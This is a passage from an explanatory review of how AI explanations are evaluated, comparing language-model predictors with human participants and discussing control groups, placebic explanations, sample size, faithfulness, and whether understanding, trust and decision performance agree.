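The type of question also affected how much explanations helped the models. Hong and Roth used two models as predictors, which they call judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker judge and GPT-4.1 the stronger. In four of six comparisons, explanations helped the weaker judge most on questions that replaced a key term. Explanations helped people most on questions with added context, but the stronger judge had little room to improve on these because it already predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker judge. A researcher who used only questions with added context could conclude that the same explanations were useful or nearly useless, depending on the judge.

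Across all the questions, the weaker judge gained about 0.30 in accuracy and the stronger one about 0.15. Hong and Roth say the stronger judge gained less because it could already predict many of the answers, which fits what Mayne and colleagues found with their predictors.

Both gains are inflated, because the judges could decline to answer and Hong and Roth counted this as wrong. Averaging their published results, the weaker judge answered about 52% of the questions without explanations and 84% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 3 points. A coin toss would have got half of the declined questions right. Replacing every refusal with a coin toss lowers the gain by half the fall in refusals:

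- Weaker judge: 31 − (32 / 2) = 15 points
- Stronger judge: 15 − (15 / 2) = 7.5 points

Around half of each gain seems to have come from judges being more willing to answer, though these estimates are rough because some of the published figures don't add up.

### What the human participants gained

The human participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. They had to answer yes or no every time. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

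Hong and Roth describe this as a measurable gain in accuracy, but it amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. They report no significance test, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Participants also made all their no-explanation predictions first, so practice may have contributed.

Participants' written reasons help show why they gained so little. Some explanations stated a rule that people could apply to the new question, but others did not address the condition that had changed. One participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still say that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, because GPT-4's explanation relied on the words "if all conditions align" and the new question had changed a condition. Some explanations distracted people who had previously been right. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took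 this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

People in this study read only explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026 with much newer models, but no people took their test. The small gain people got from GPT-4's explanations may therefore not hold for newer models, and people may not get the larger gains that Mayne and colleagues found.

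### What a model's score says about people

A language model reads every word of an explanation, doesn't get tired or bored, and can apply a stated rule to thousands of cases without forgetting it. Applicant A may skim the lender's letter once and have to remember it months later. The improvement in the model's predictions is therefore better evidence of how much useful information an explanation contains than of how much a person would learn from it.

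For example, Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, with their full chains of thought, which averaged 722. Predictors did better with the shorter explanations. People would probably find the full chains of thought even harder to use, but a test with models can't measure how much harder.

A predictor may also share assumptions with the model it is predicting. Two models trained on similar text might both treat a new employee as likely to leave, so one could fill gaps in the other's explanation that would puzzle a person. Mayne and colleagues tested whether predictors gain more from explanations by models in their own family. Gemma 3 27B seemed to gain more from Gemma explanations, but the OpenAI predictors showed no such bias, and Gemini 3 Flash gained relatively little from Gemini explanations. These results suggest no consistent advantage within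 families, but they can't rule out an effect from tendencies that all language models share.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "LLM simulators can bypass explanations". A simulator that can already predict how models tend to answer a question has little need for the explanation. The same explanation could still teach a newcomer a great deal, so a simulator's gain is not an upper limit on what people could gain.

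The same paper reports that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and a related study found that models' own chains of thought helped with prediction substantially more than feature contributions put into words. A lender choosing between these two kinds of explanation would still need to know whether chains of thought also help people more.

### Comparing the two kinds of test-taker

Several studies have compared people with models directly, most often by checking how well their judgements agree. These figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

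| Task | People with each other | People with GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: yes/no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues: which of two replies people prefer | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues: news summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues: medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The older GPT-3 did much worse in Chen and colleagues' study (0.34 and 0.06), so each new predictor has to be checked separately. In the second row, people agreed poorly with each other, so matching them there shows little.

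These results support using a model in place of annotators to judge what an explanation implies or whether a point appears in a text. They don't show that explanations help people and models equally. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to pass an exam and follow strict rules about what counted as implied, so they weren't trained to think like ordinary readers. Limpijankit and colleagues' annotators didn't predict outputs.

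People and model judges agreed much less when Hong and Roth had them predict the same answers. The weaker judge matched people's yes/no predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The stronger judge averaged about 57% in both conditions, so a more capable model was not a better stand-in for these participants. In a 2020 study by Hase and colleagues, people and a language model also agreed only weakly about which explanations helped.

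Other comparisons are more favourable. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program (not a language model) to take the test and compared its results with those of people, including participants in Hase and Bansal's study. It reports that the program did better with explanations that helped people than with those that didn't. The new experiments had only 20 people for each type of explanation, which was enough to confirm large differences but too few to rank explanations with similar effects.

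*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) mentions a study that replaced the participants in an earlier experiment with seven language models and reproduced some of its conclusions. That is encouraging, but a researcher testing a new explanation can't tell whether language models would lead to the same conclusion as human participants.

The lender could use models to find obvious faults in 20 draft letters, such as a sentence that leads every model to expect the wrong decision, and then test the best few drafts on people. It should also test one or two drafts that the models did badly with. If people learn more from those drafts, screening with models is selecting the wrong letters.

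## Separating the explanation's effect from other causes

Suppose a group of people read the lender's letters to ten applicants, predict its decisions on 20 new ones, and get 70% right. The letters may have taught them how the lender decides, but other causes could have produced the same score:

- *Prior knowledge*: anyone might guess that missed payments count against an applicant.
- *Practice*: people often get better at a type of question by answering more of them.
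- *Feedback*: someone who finds out whether each guess was right can work out part of the formula without an explanation.
- *Extra time*: people spend longer on a case that comes with text. In *Less or More* (2025), explanations significantly increased the time people took to choose one of an AI's recommendations.
- *The AI's outputs*: a letter that explains a refusal also reveals that the lender refused, and ten decisions side by side say a good deal about the cutoff.

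Testing the same people before they read the letters accounts only for prior knowledge. Stumpf and colleagues similarly argue that when experts use explanations to improve a model, a change from before to after doesn't show that the explanations helped, so the study also needs experts who do the same work without them.

### Comparison groups

The lender can separate most of these causes by randomly dividing people into four groups. Everyone studies the same ten applicants and takes the same test. These results are invented:

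| What people see about the ten applicants | Correct predictions | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Their details | 55% | – |
| Details and the lender's decisions | 63% | +8 points |
| Details, decisions and an explanation without content | 66% | +3 points |
| Details, decisions and feature contributions | 70% | +4 points |

People who never see a decision do 5 points better than guessing because of prior knowledge and any practice they get from the test. Seeing the decisions adds 8 points. An explanation without content, such as "The program considered this applicant's details and reached its decision", adds 3 more, perhaps because people look at each case for longer when they have something to read. Only the last 4 points come from the content of the contributions.

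Which gain matters depends on the claim. If the lender already tells applicants its decisions and wants to know whether adding contributions is worthwhile, it can count all 7 points. It can count only 4 if it claims that applicants learn from the numbers.

Leaving out a control group that sees only the AI's decisions can lead a study to overstate the effect of explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 people made decisions with an AI's help. Explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing how confident the AI was. Rong and colleagues warn that when a study compares explanations only with each other, one will always come out best, even if none is better than no explanation.

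Nobody in the invented study gets feedback. If the lender added it, every group that sees decisions should get the same amount. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, a 2022 study of what people learn from working with an AI, compared feedback with and without explanations. People who got minimal feedback had an average learning score of 0.138, while those whose feedback came with an explanation averaged 0.320. The difference reappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 270 new people. Feedback alone can't account for it, but extra reading time might.

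Each person should be in only one group, because nobody can unlearn the contributions before trying the next condition. Slightly over 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed worked this way. In about 30%, everyone went through every condition, which takes fewer people and is popular when participants are doctors or other specialists. The rest combined the two designs. A lender that also wanted to test an introduction would run each explanation condition with and without it, which would double the number of groups.

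Stumpf and colleagues outline a study of nurses who choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed. One group would see only the AI's ranking of patients, and two others would also see explanations, each group a different kind. The comparison is sound, but in the optional prediction test the explanation groups would also see explanations for the new patients, which could reveal the AI's ranking.

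### Explanations without content

Psychologists have studied empty explanations since at least 1978, when Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. They called such information *placebic*. Eiband and colleagues later tested placebic explanations in an app that recommends healthy food and found that they raised trust as much as real explanations did.

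An explanation counts as empty only if its readers already know the information in it. The participants in the invented study can see each applicant's income, missed payments and years in the job, so they learn little from a sentence naming these three features. An applicant who didn't know what the lender looks at would learn something from the same sentence.

Some researchers use random explanations as a comparison instead, and Rong and colleagues recommend them when a study compares several methods. But a random letter might say that a low income had raised someone's score. People who believed it would make worse predictions, which would make the real letter look better than it is. An empty explanation is safer because it contains no false information.

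In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared giving people no explanations, empty explanations, or what they call *actionable* explanations, which contain new information people can use. They recruited 189 people in the United States online and put 63 in each group. Participants chose the age at which someone should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetime. Each scenario gave the basic benefit and lifespan of a single person or a couple. An online calculator supplied the right answers, and the researchers wrote the explanations.

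After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages and how far off they had been. The group without explanations saw nothing more. When the best age was 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 paid the most in the long run. The actionable explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should wait to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then made 18 choices in ten test scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

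| Average error per choice, in years | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Explanations without content | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the group with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty explanations (p = 0.0025), but not than the group with no explanations (p = 0.073). It earned significantly higher bonuses than both (p = 0.0075 and p = 0.036). There is therefore good evidence that actionable explanations work better than empty ones, but the evidence that they work better than no explanation depends on the measure. The actionable group's errors still averaged two and a half years, out of a possible eight.

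The group given empty explanations did slightly worse than the group given none, which accounts for about a third of the gap between actionable and empty explanations. That difference may be chance, but empty text could also distract people or waste their time. If so, a study that compared real explanations only with empty ones might overstate how much people learned from the real ones.

Satisfaction ratings did not match the learning results. People were about equally satisfied with the AI (within half a point on a seven-point scale) whether its explanations were empty or actionable. Satisfaction with the practice did not differ significantly among the three groups. Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanations, but found no significant difference.

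Ratings of satisfaction with the AI would not have helped a developer choose the kind of text that taught people more. This is good evidence against using satisfaction as a stand-in for learning. It is weaker evidence about perceived understanding, since two of the three statements about the AI concerned enjoyment. The actionable group rated the explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher for helping them understand, a difference too small for this study to confirm or rule out.

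People who made smaller errors in the test tended to be more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error). But they gave their ratings after seeing their test results, so they may have been rating how well they had done.

The same team had a similar result in an earlier experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which taught chess tactics to three groups under the same conditions. The group with empty explanations had the best average score in practice and the worst in the test, a fall of 21%. The group with actionable explanations did significantly better in the test than the group with empty ones, but not significantly better than the group with none. The analysis left out unfinished attempts and those with many mistakes, which cut the sample from 97 people to 70 and may have removed some of those who had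 learned least.

### What people already believe

Comparison groups show how much an explanation helped these participants, but other people might gain more or less from it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that the gain depends on people's own intuitions about the task. They distinguish three things a person might try to work out about a case: the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether the AI is wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

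1. Explanation methods usually work from the AI model alone, without any separate source of right answers.
2. If people can't see the AI's output, an explanation can help them predict it, whatever they know about the subject.
3. If they can see the output, an explanation tells them nothing more about the right answer unless they can compare it with something they know.
4. Without such knowledge, it can't help them notice the AI's mistakes either.

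Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can show the alien that the AI connects this string of letters with sport, but not whether that connection is correct. Similarly, "missed payments −5" doesn't reveal an error in the lender's records. Applicant A can spot such an error only by knowing that they missed one payment, not two.

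This proof concerns what a perfectly rational reader could gain from explanations of single cases, so it doesn't predict how much real readers will gain. It also assumes that the AI already gives the best answer its information allows.

Chen and colleagues then tested how intuitions affect people's decisions. In their experiment, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and a note of which feature mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers renamed age and education "feature A" and "feature B", so that they couldn't rely much on common sense. This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, while those who saw the real names agreed 54.3% of the time.

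Among the people who saw the real feature names, 70 believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When the AI's prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the explanation must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured agreement with an invented AI, not understanding, and it had no comparison group without explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly confirm their theorems.

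Their argument affects the choice of test. To find out whether people understand the AI, a researcher should hide its outputs on the test cases and ask people to predict them, because explanations can help people predict outputs even if they know nothing about the subject. To find out whether people can catch the AI's mistakes, the researcher needs participants who know as much about the subject as the intended users. For example, a letter that helps loan officers find wrongful refusals might not help students. Chen and colleagues also advise controlling or measuring people's intuitions, for example by asking which feature matters most before anyone sees the AI.

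The lender could stop people from relying on their intuitions by calling its features A, B and C. People would then have to learn everything from the letter, which makes its effect easier to measure. But the letter is also meant to correct false beliefs, such as that any missed payment leads to refusal, and people would not bring those beliefs to unnamed features. A test with real names should therefore include some cases where common sense gives the wrong answer.

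### How many people to test

Random assignment still leaves some difference between groups by chance, and a small study can't tell this apart from a modest effect. For two groups of equal size, the usual calculation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance, called its *power*, of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) describes both figures as common choices.

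Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and the lender wants to detect a difference of 0.10. It needs 2 × 7.84 × (0.20 / 0.10)² = 62.7, or about 63 people in each group. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. To detect the 4-point difference due to the contributions in the invented study, the lender would need about 392 people in each of the two groups it compares.

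*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) compared people who saw counterfactual explanations of an image classifier with a control group. The groups differed by 0.28 standard deviations in how well they predicted the classifier's outputs (p = 0.258). Judging by the paper's statistics, each group had about 33 people, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 200 per group. The result therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals made no difference.

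Before their 2026 study of the Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among the three conditions for each of the two types of explanation. Average scores of 60%, 66% and 72% would be such a difference if individuals' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. They needed 53 people in each of the six conditions, or 318 in total, and recruited 320.

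Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies of explainable AI from 2012 to 2022 and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Only 15 of the 126 purely quantitative studies reported a power calculation. Yet 68% of all the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general.

Many samples are also small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one quantitative studies had 16 or fewer users, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as validating explanations with people, 13 did not report the number of participants.

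### Pre-tests, new cases, later tests and preregistration

A *pre-test* measures what people know before they see any explanation. It shows whether one group happened to start ahead, and it can make a study more precise. If pre-test and final scores correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the pre-test cuts the number of people needed by about a quarter, from 63 to 47 in each group. Taking the pre-test also gives people practice and hints at what to look for, so every group has to take it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend testing people before and after explanations, but researchers often don't. Hase and Bansal used a pre-test, as did Mindlin and colleagues. Chromik and colleagues did not, and Shymanski and colleagues don't report one for the pension study.

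Prediction studies commonly test people on new cases so that they can't rely on remembered answers. *Incremental XAI* (2024) separates predictions that people make with the AI's explanation in view from those they make without it, and calls the second ability *sustained understanding*. Applicants need only the first ability to read a letter they have kept, but they need sustained understanding to judge an application that no letter covers.

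*Delayed tests* show whether learning lasts. Applicant A may wait months before applying again, and a score five minutes after reading the letter poorly predicts what A will remember by then. Few experiments on AI explanations include a delayed test. Kulesza and colleagues retested participants on the fifth day, and Narayan did so after 24 to 36 hours. A delayed test can check memory and understanding separately, since someone might remember "years in the job" but not whether it helped or hurt the application. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), people first named aloud the features they remembered as relevant to the AI's decision, then indicated whether each feature had raised or lowered the estimated risk.

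Some people drop out before a delayed test, as they did in Narayan's study, and those who return may get help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied how well learners retained mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, scores on questions that AI could easily answer rose relative to scores on other questions in unsupervised tests, but fell in supervised ones. The most likely reason is that unsupervised learners used AI to answer. A chatbot couldn't work out the lender's hidden formula by itself, but it could help someone who pasted in the letter. For a delayed online test, the lender should therefore supervise people by video or ask questions that a chatbot can't answer from the letter.

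*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, the measures, the planned number of participants and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. A researcher who runs five independent tests of an explanation that does nothing has a 23% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). In the pension study, actionable explanations did significantly better than no explanation on bonuses but not on errors. If the researchers had named one main measure in advance, readers would know which result to rely on.

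Rong and colleagues say preregistration has been common in recent years, though *Beyond Satisfaction* doesn't mention a preregistration. Repeating a study with new participants can also catch chance results, but few researchers in explainable AI have done this, according to a talk in the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues.

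## When the measures disagree

Even a well-designed experiment can produce conflicting results. One letter may get higher ratings while another leads to better predictions, and someone who predicts the lender's decisions well may describe its formula wrongly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected predictions, written accounts and ratings from the same 200 people, so their data can show how far the three measures agree.

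### Peaks and valleys

Baer and colleagues wanted to know whether people learn less from less faithful explanations. This meant controlling exactly how faithful each explanation was, and making sure people couldn't get the answers in some other way. They invented an AI that sorts wavy lines into two classes, and a program drew each line in two steps:

1. It made a random walk of 200 points, in which each point is a small random step up or down from the one before.
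2. It added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a stretch of 30 points at a random place.

The random walk had peaks and valleys about as large, so people could rarely tell by eye which one decided the class. The lines didn't represent anything and the axes had no labels, so subject knowledge didn't help either. Participants had to rely on a heatmap that highlighted the part of the line behind the AI's decision. The heatmap showed where to look, but not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley, so people could keep it in view during the test without it giving away the answer.

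One group saw fully faithful heatmaps, which highlighted the stretch with the added shape. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Participants predicted the classes of 20 lines with feedback and another 20 without. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements about the explanations.

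| Faithfulness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. When faithfulness dropped from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, but this result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The next drop in faithfulness lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, which is statistically significant. The last lowered it by only 1.9 points, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% faithfulness, below which further losses make little difference.

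A steady decline would fit these results about as well. The first two steps were similar in size, and people in the 70% group were only 4.4 points better than guessing, so they had almost no room to get worse. There is stronger evidence that a heatmap with 30% of its highlighting in the wrong place was nearly useless for this task.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Even with fully faithful heatmaps, people tended to do either very well or little better than chance. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly. Someone guessing would manage that about once in 170 attempts, so these people had clearly learned something. Their written accounts give a different picture of how much:

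| Fully faithful heatmaps | Stated the right rule | Stated a wrong rule or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% correct | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Below 80% | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 14 | 37 | 51 |

Nearly everyone who could state the rule could also use it, but about half of the people who predicted best could not state it. Nine of them named something else, and two said they had found no pattern.

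Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned to connect certain shapes with certain classes without realising what the AI used, or may have known but struggled to put it into words. The marking could also have been too strict. An answer that mentioned a trend counted as wrong, but someone who writes that the line "goes up" might be describing one side of a peak. The two coders agreed on 86.5% of the answers before discussing them, but they followed the same scheme, so their agreement doesn't rule out that it was too strict.

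The 85% group also had the opposite mismatch. Of the 17 people who stated the right rule, nine scored below 80% on the predictions. They may have known what the AI was looking for but been misled about where to find it by misplaced highlighting. A prediction test that lets people see the explanation can't distinguish between people misunderstanding the AI and the explanation being wrong.

### When ratings follow the scores

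People's ratings fell much less than their accuracy did. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, 40% still agreed, as did 37% in the 55% group, although both groups did little better than guessing.

Among people shown fully faithful heatmaps, those who predicted better tended to give higher ratings, but the correlations were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.28 to 0.43 for the five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may reflect understanding only when explanations are faithful.

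Part of this pattern has a simpler cause. Ratings can't follow differences in scores that come from luck. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For a test with *k* right-or-wrong questions, a standard estimate called KR-21 uses the average number of correct answers *M* and the standard deviation *s*:

reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M(k − M) / (k × s²))

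With fully faithful heatmaps, people averaged 13.8 correct answers out of 20 with a standard deviation of 4.74, which gives a reliability of about 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the 85% group, 0.29 for the 70% group and 0.21 for the 55% group. Most of the variation in the last two groups' scores was therefore luck, so even an excellent rating scale would have correlated weakly with those scores.

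The 85% group is more informative, because its scores varied for reasons other than chance, but most of the ratings didn't correlate with them. But a correlation among 51 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

Baer and colleagues preregistered their comparisons of accuracy but describe their analyses of ratings and written rules as exploratory. They also acknowledge that their invented AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake, and that errors in real heatmaps may be noisier than a sideways shift. Because every group saw heatmaps, they can't tell whether the poor ones distracted people or merely failed to help. They couldn't verify how hard the online participants tried.

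These limits matter most for the percentages. A developer can't assume that a heatmap with a faithfulness score of 85% on some other measure will work as these did. The finding that faithful explanations don't guarantee understanding is better supported, since more than half of the participants in the best group scored below 80% on a simple rule, and all of them had at least a bachelor's degree.

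### From predicting an AI to working with it

Most people learn about an AI to do something else, such as decide whether to accept its advice. Prediction scores would be more useful if people who scored higher also tended to do better at such tasks.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with real decisions about food. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

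In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 different people made the decisions themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations. Each person who saw explanations saw both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
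| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task showed no difference between explanations that used similar meals and those that listed ingredients. People who made real decisions noticed the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw similar meals, but they trusted the ingredient lists more. People in the prediction task trusted the similar meals more, so trust ratings from one task would have been misleading about the other. People rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about the same with either kind of explanation.

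Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is attention, because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do but can make a decision without reading them. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely, although such a small group could have differed for other reasons.

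The experiments show convincingly that trust can change with the task. They are weaker evidence that prediction scores fail to forecast decisions, because they compared only two kinds of explanation and the prediction task had a flaw. Participants saw the true fat content, so they could have matched the AI's answers 75% of the time by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer. They matched only 64% of the time. A better prediction test might have detected the advantage of showing similar meals.

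### Easier to predict, harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The two-feature formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all of them, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

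In the first experiment, people predicted the model's price for each apartment, saw the price it actually gave, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices most accurately. But their own estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prices than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

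The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Anyone who knew the formula could have worked out that the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. Yet people who saw a formula corrected the price less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who saw a formula did not correct the model less than the others did. In the fourth, the researchers warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw a formula again corrected the model less, but the difference was not significant among people who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the formula probably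 distracted people from the apartment itself.

People who saw the eight-feature formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who saw no formula, even though that version of the model was the hardest to predict. Being good at predicting the model therefore can't be what stopped people from correcting it. Knowing how a model works can still help people who look for its mistakes. The researchers, for example, used the large weight on bathrooms to choose apartments that the model would get wrong.

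People may also start to think like the model. In a pilot study, people who saw the two-feature formula made guesses closer to the model's price before they had seen that price, probably because they had learned how much value the formula gives a bathroom. At the lender, a loan officer who learns that a missed payment lowers a score by five points may come to see that as a fair penalty. The officer would then predict refusals very well but be less likely to question them.

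### Understanding and persuasion

An explanation may also change decisions by making an AI's advice more convincing. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured what people understood and how often they followed advice in separate experiments. Healthy volunteers imagined they had diabetes, and a fictional system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, based on factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature. The advice came with rules ("if the temperature was above 30 degrees..."), examples of similar past situations, or no explanation.

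The first experiment tested 45 people on 30 new situations. Those who had seen rules were significantly better at identifying which of three factors had decided the advice, but not at predicting the advice. They also rated their understanding significantly higher than people who had seen no explanations. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (−0.01) and a weak, non-significant correlation with how well they identified the factor (0.19).

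In the second experiment, another 45 people decided whether to follow the system's advice, which was right two-thirds of the time. They first practised with feedback that revealed the system's mistakes. People who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often but did not make significantly better decisions.

With about 15 people in each group, both experiments could have missed useful effects. The finding that rules persuaded people is also fragile (p = 0.049), and it depends on leaving out one participant who rarely followed the advice. The evidence that examples persuaded people is stronger (p < 0.001). Because the two experiments used different people, van der Waa and colleagues couldn't check whether those who understood the system best also made the best decisions.

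Persuasion can improve decisions without improving understanding. Suppose the lender's program is right about 80 of 100 applications, and loan officers accept 70% of its right decisions and 70% of its wrong ones. When they overrule the program, they make the opposite decision, so they get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 right. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 90% of both, they get 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 right, but they catch only two of the program's 20 mistakes instead of six.

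An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should report results for correct and wrong advice separately. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. Performance improved, but the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

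### Reviews that measure decisions

Recent reviews combine many more experiments, but they measure joint performance rather than understanding. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The gain was significantly larger when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002).

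That difference may not be due to the explanations, because it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory for this reason. They also warn that the AI agents may have missed studies or misread results, and they checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. They excluded papers that reported people's experience of the system but not their performance, and the results don't show what participants learned.

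In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues to see whether people working with an AI outperformed the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but never found out whether their decisions were right, they did worse than that benchmark by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

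Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback might help people learn when to believe an explanation. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. People could also perform better by learning how often the AI is right, without learning how it works.

Few experiments could link people's understanding to their joint performance with an AI. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, 25 of the 97 papers tested understanding and 20 measured joint performance, but only five did both. Explanations generally improved perceived understanding but had mixed effects on demonstrated understanding.

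### Different abilities or poor tests

These disagreements may arise because understanding consists of several abilities and each test accurately measures a different one. A person could, for example, be able to predict what an AI will do but not explain it or catch its mistakes. Some of the tests may also be poor, so that a person who understands the AI gets a low score or one who doesn't gets a high score.

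A researcher can start by checking each test's reliability, because two unreliable tests will disagree even if they measure the same thing. Psychologists estimate how strongly two tests would correlate without random error by using this formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose prediction scores and marks for written accounts of the lender correlate at 0.40. If both tests have a reliability of 0.50, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, so they probably measure much the same ability. If both have a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44, so they probably measure different things. High reliability doesn't show that both tests measure understanding, since one could be a reliable test of writing skill.

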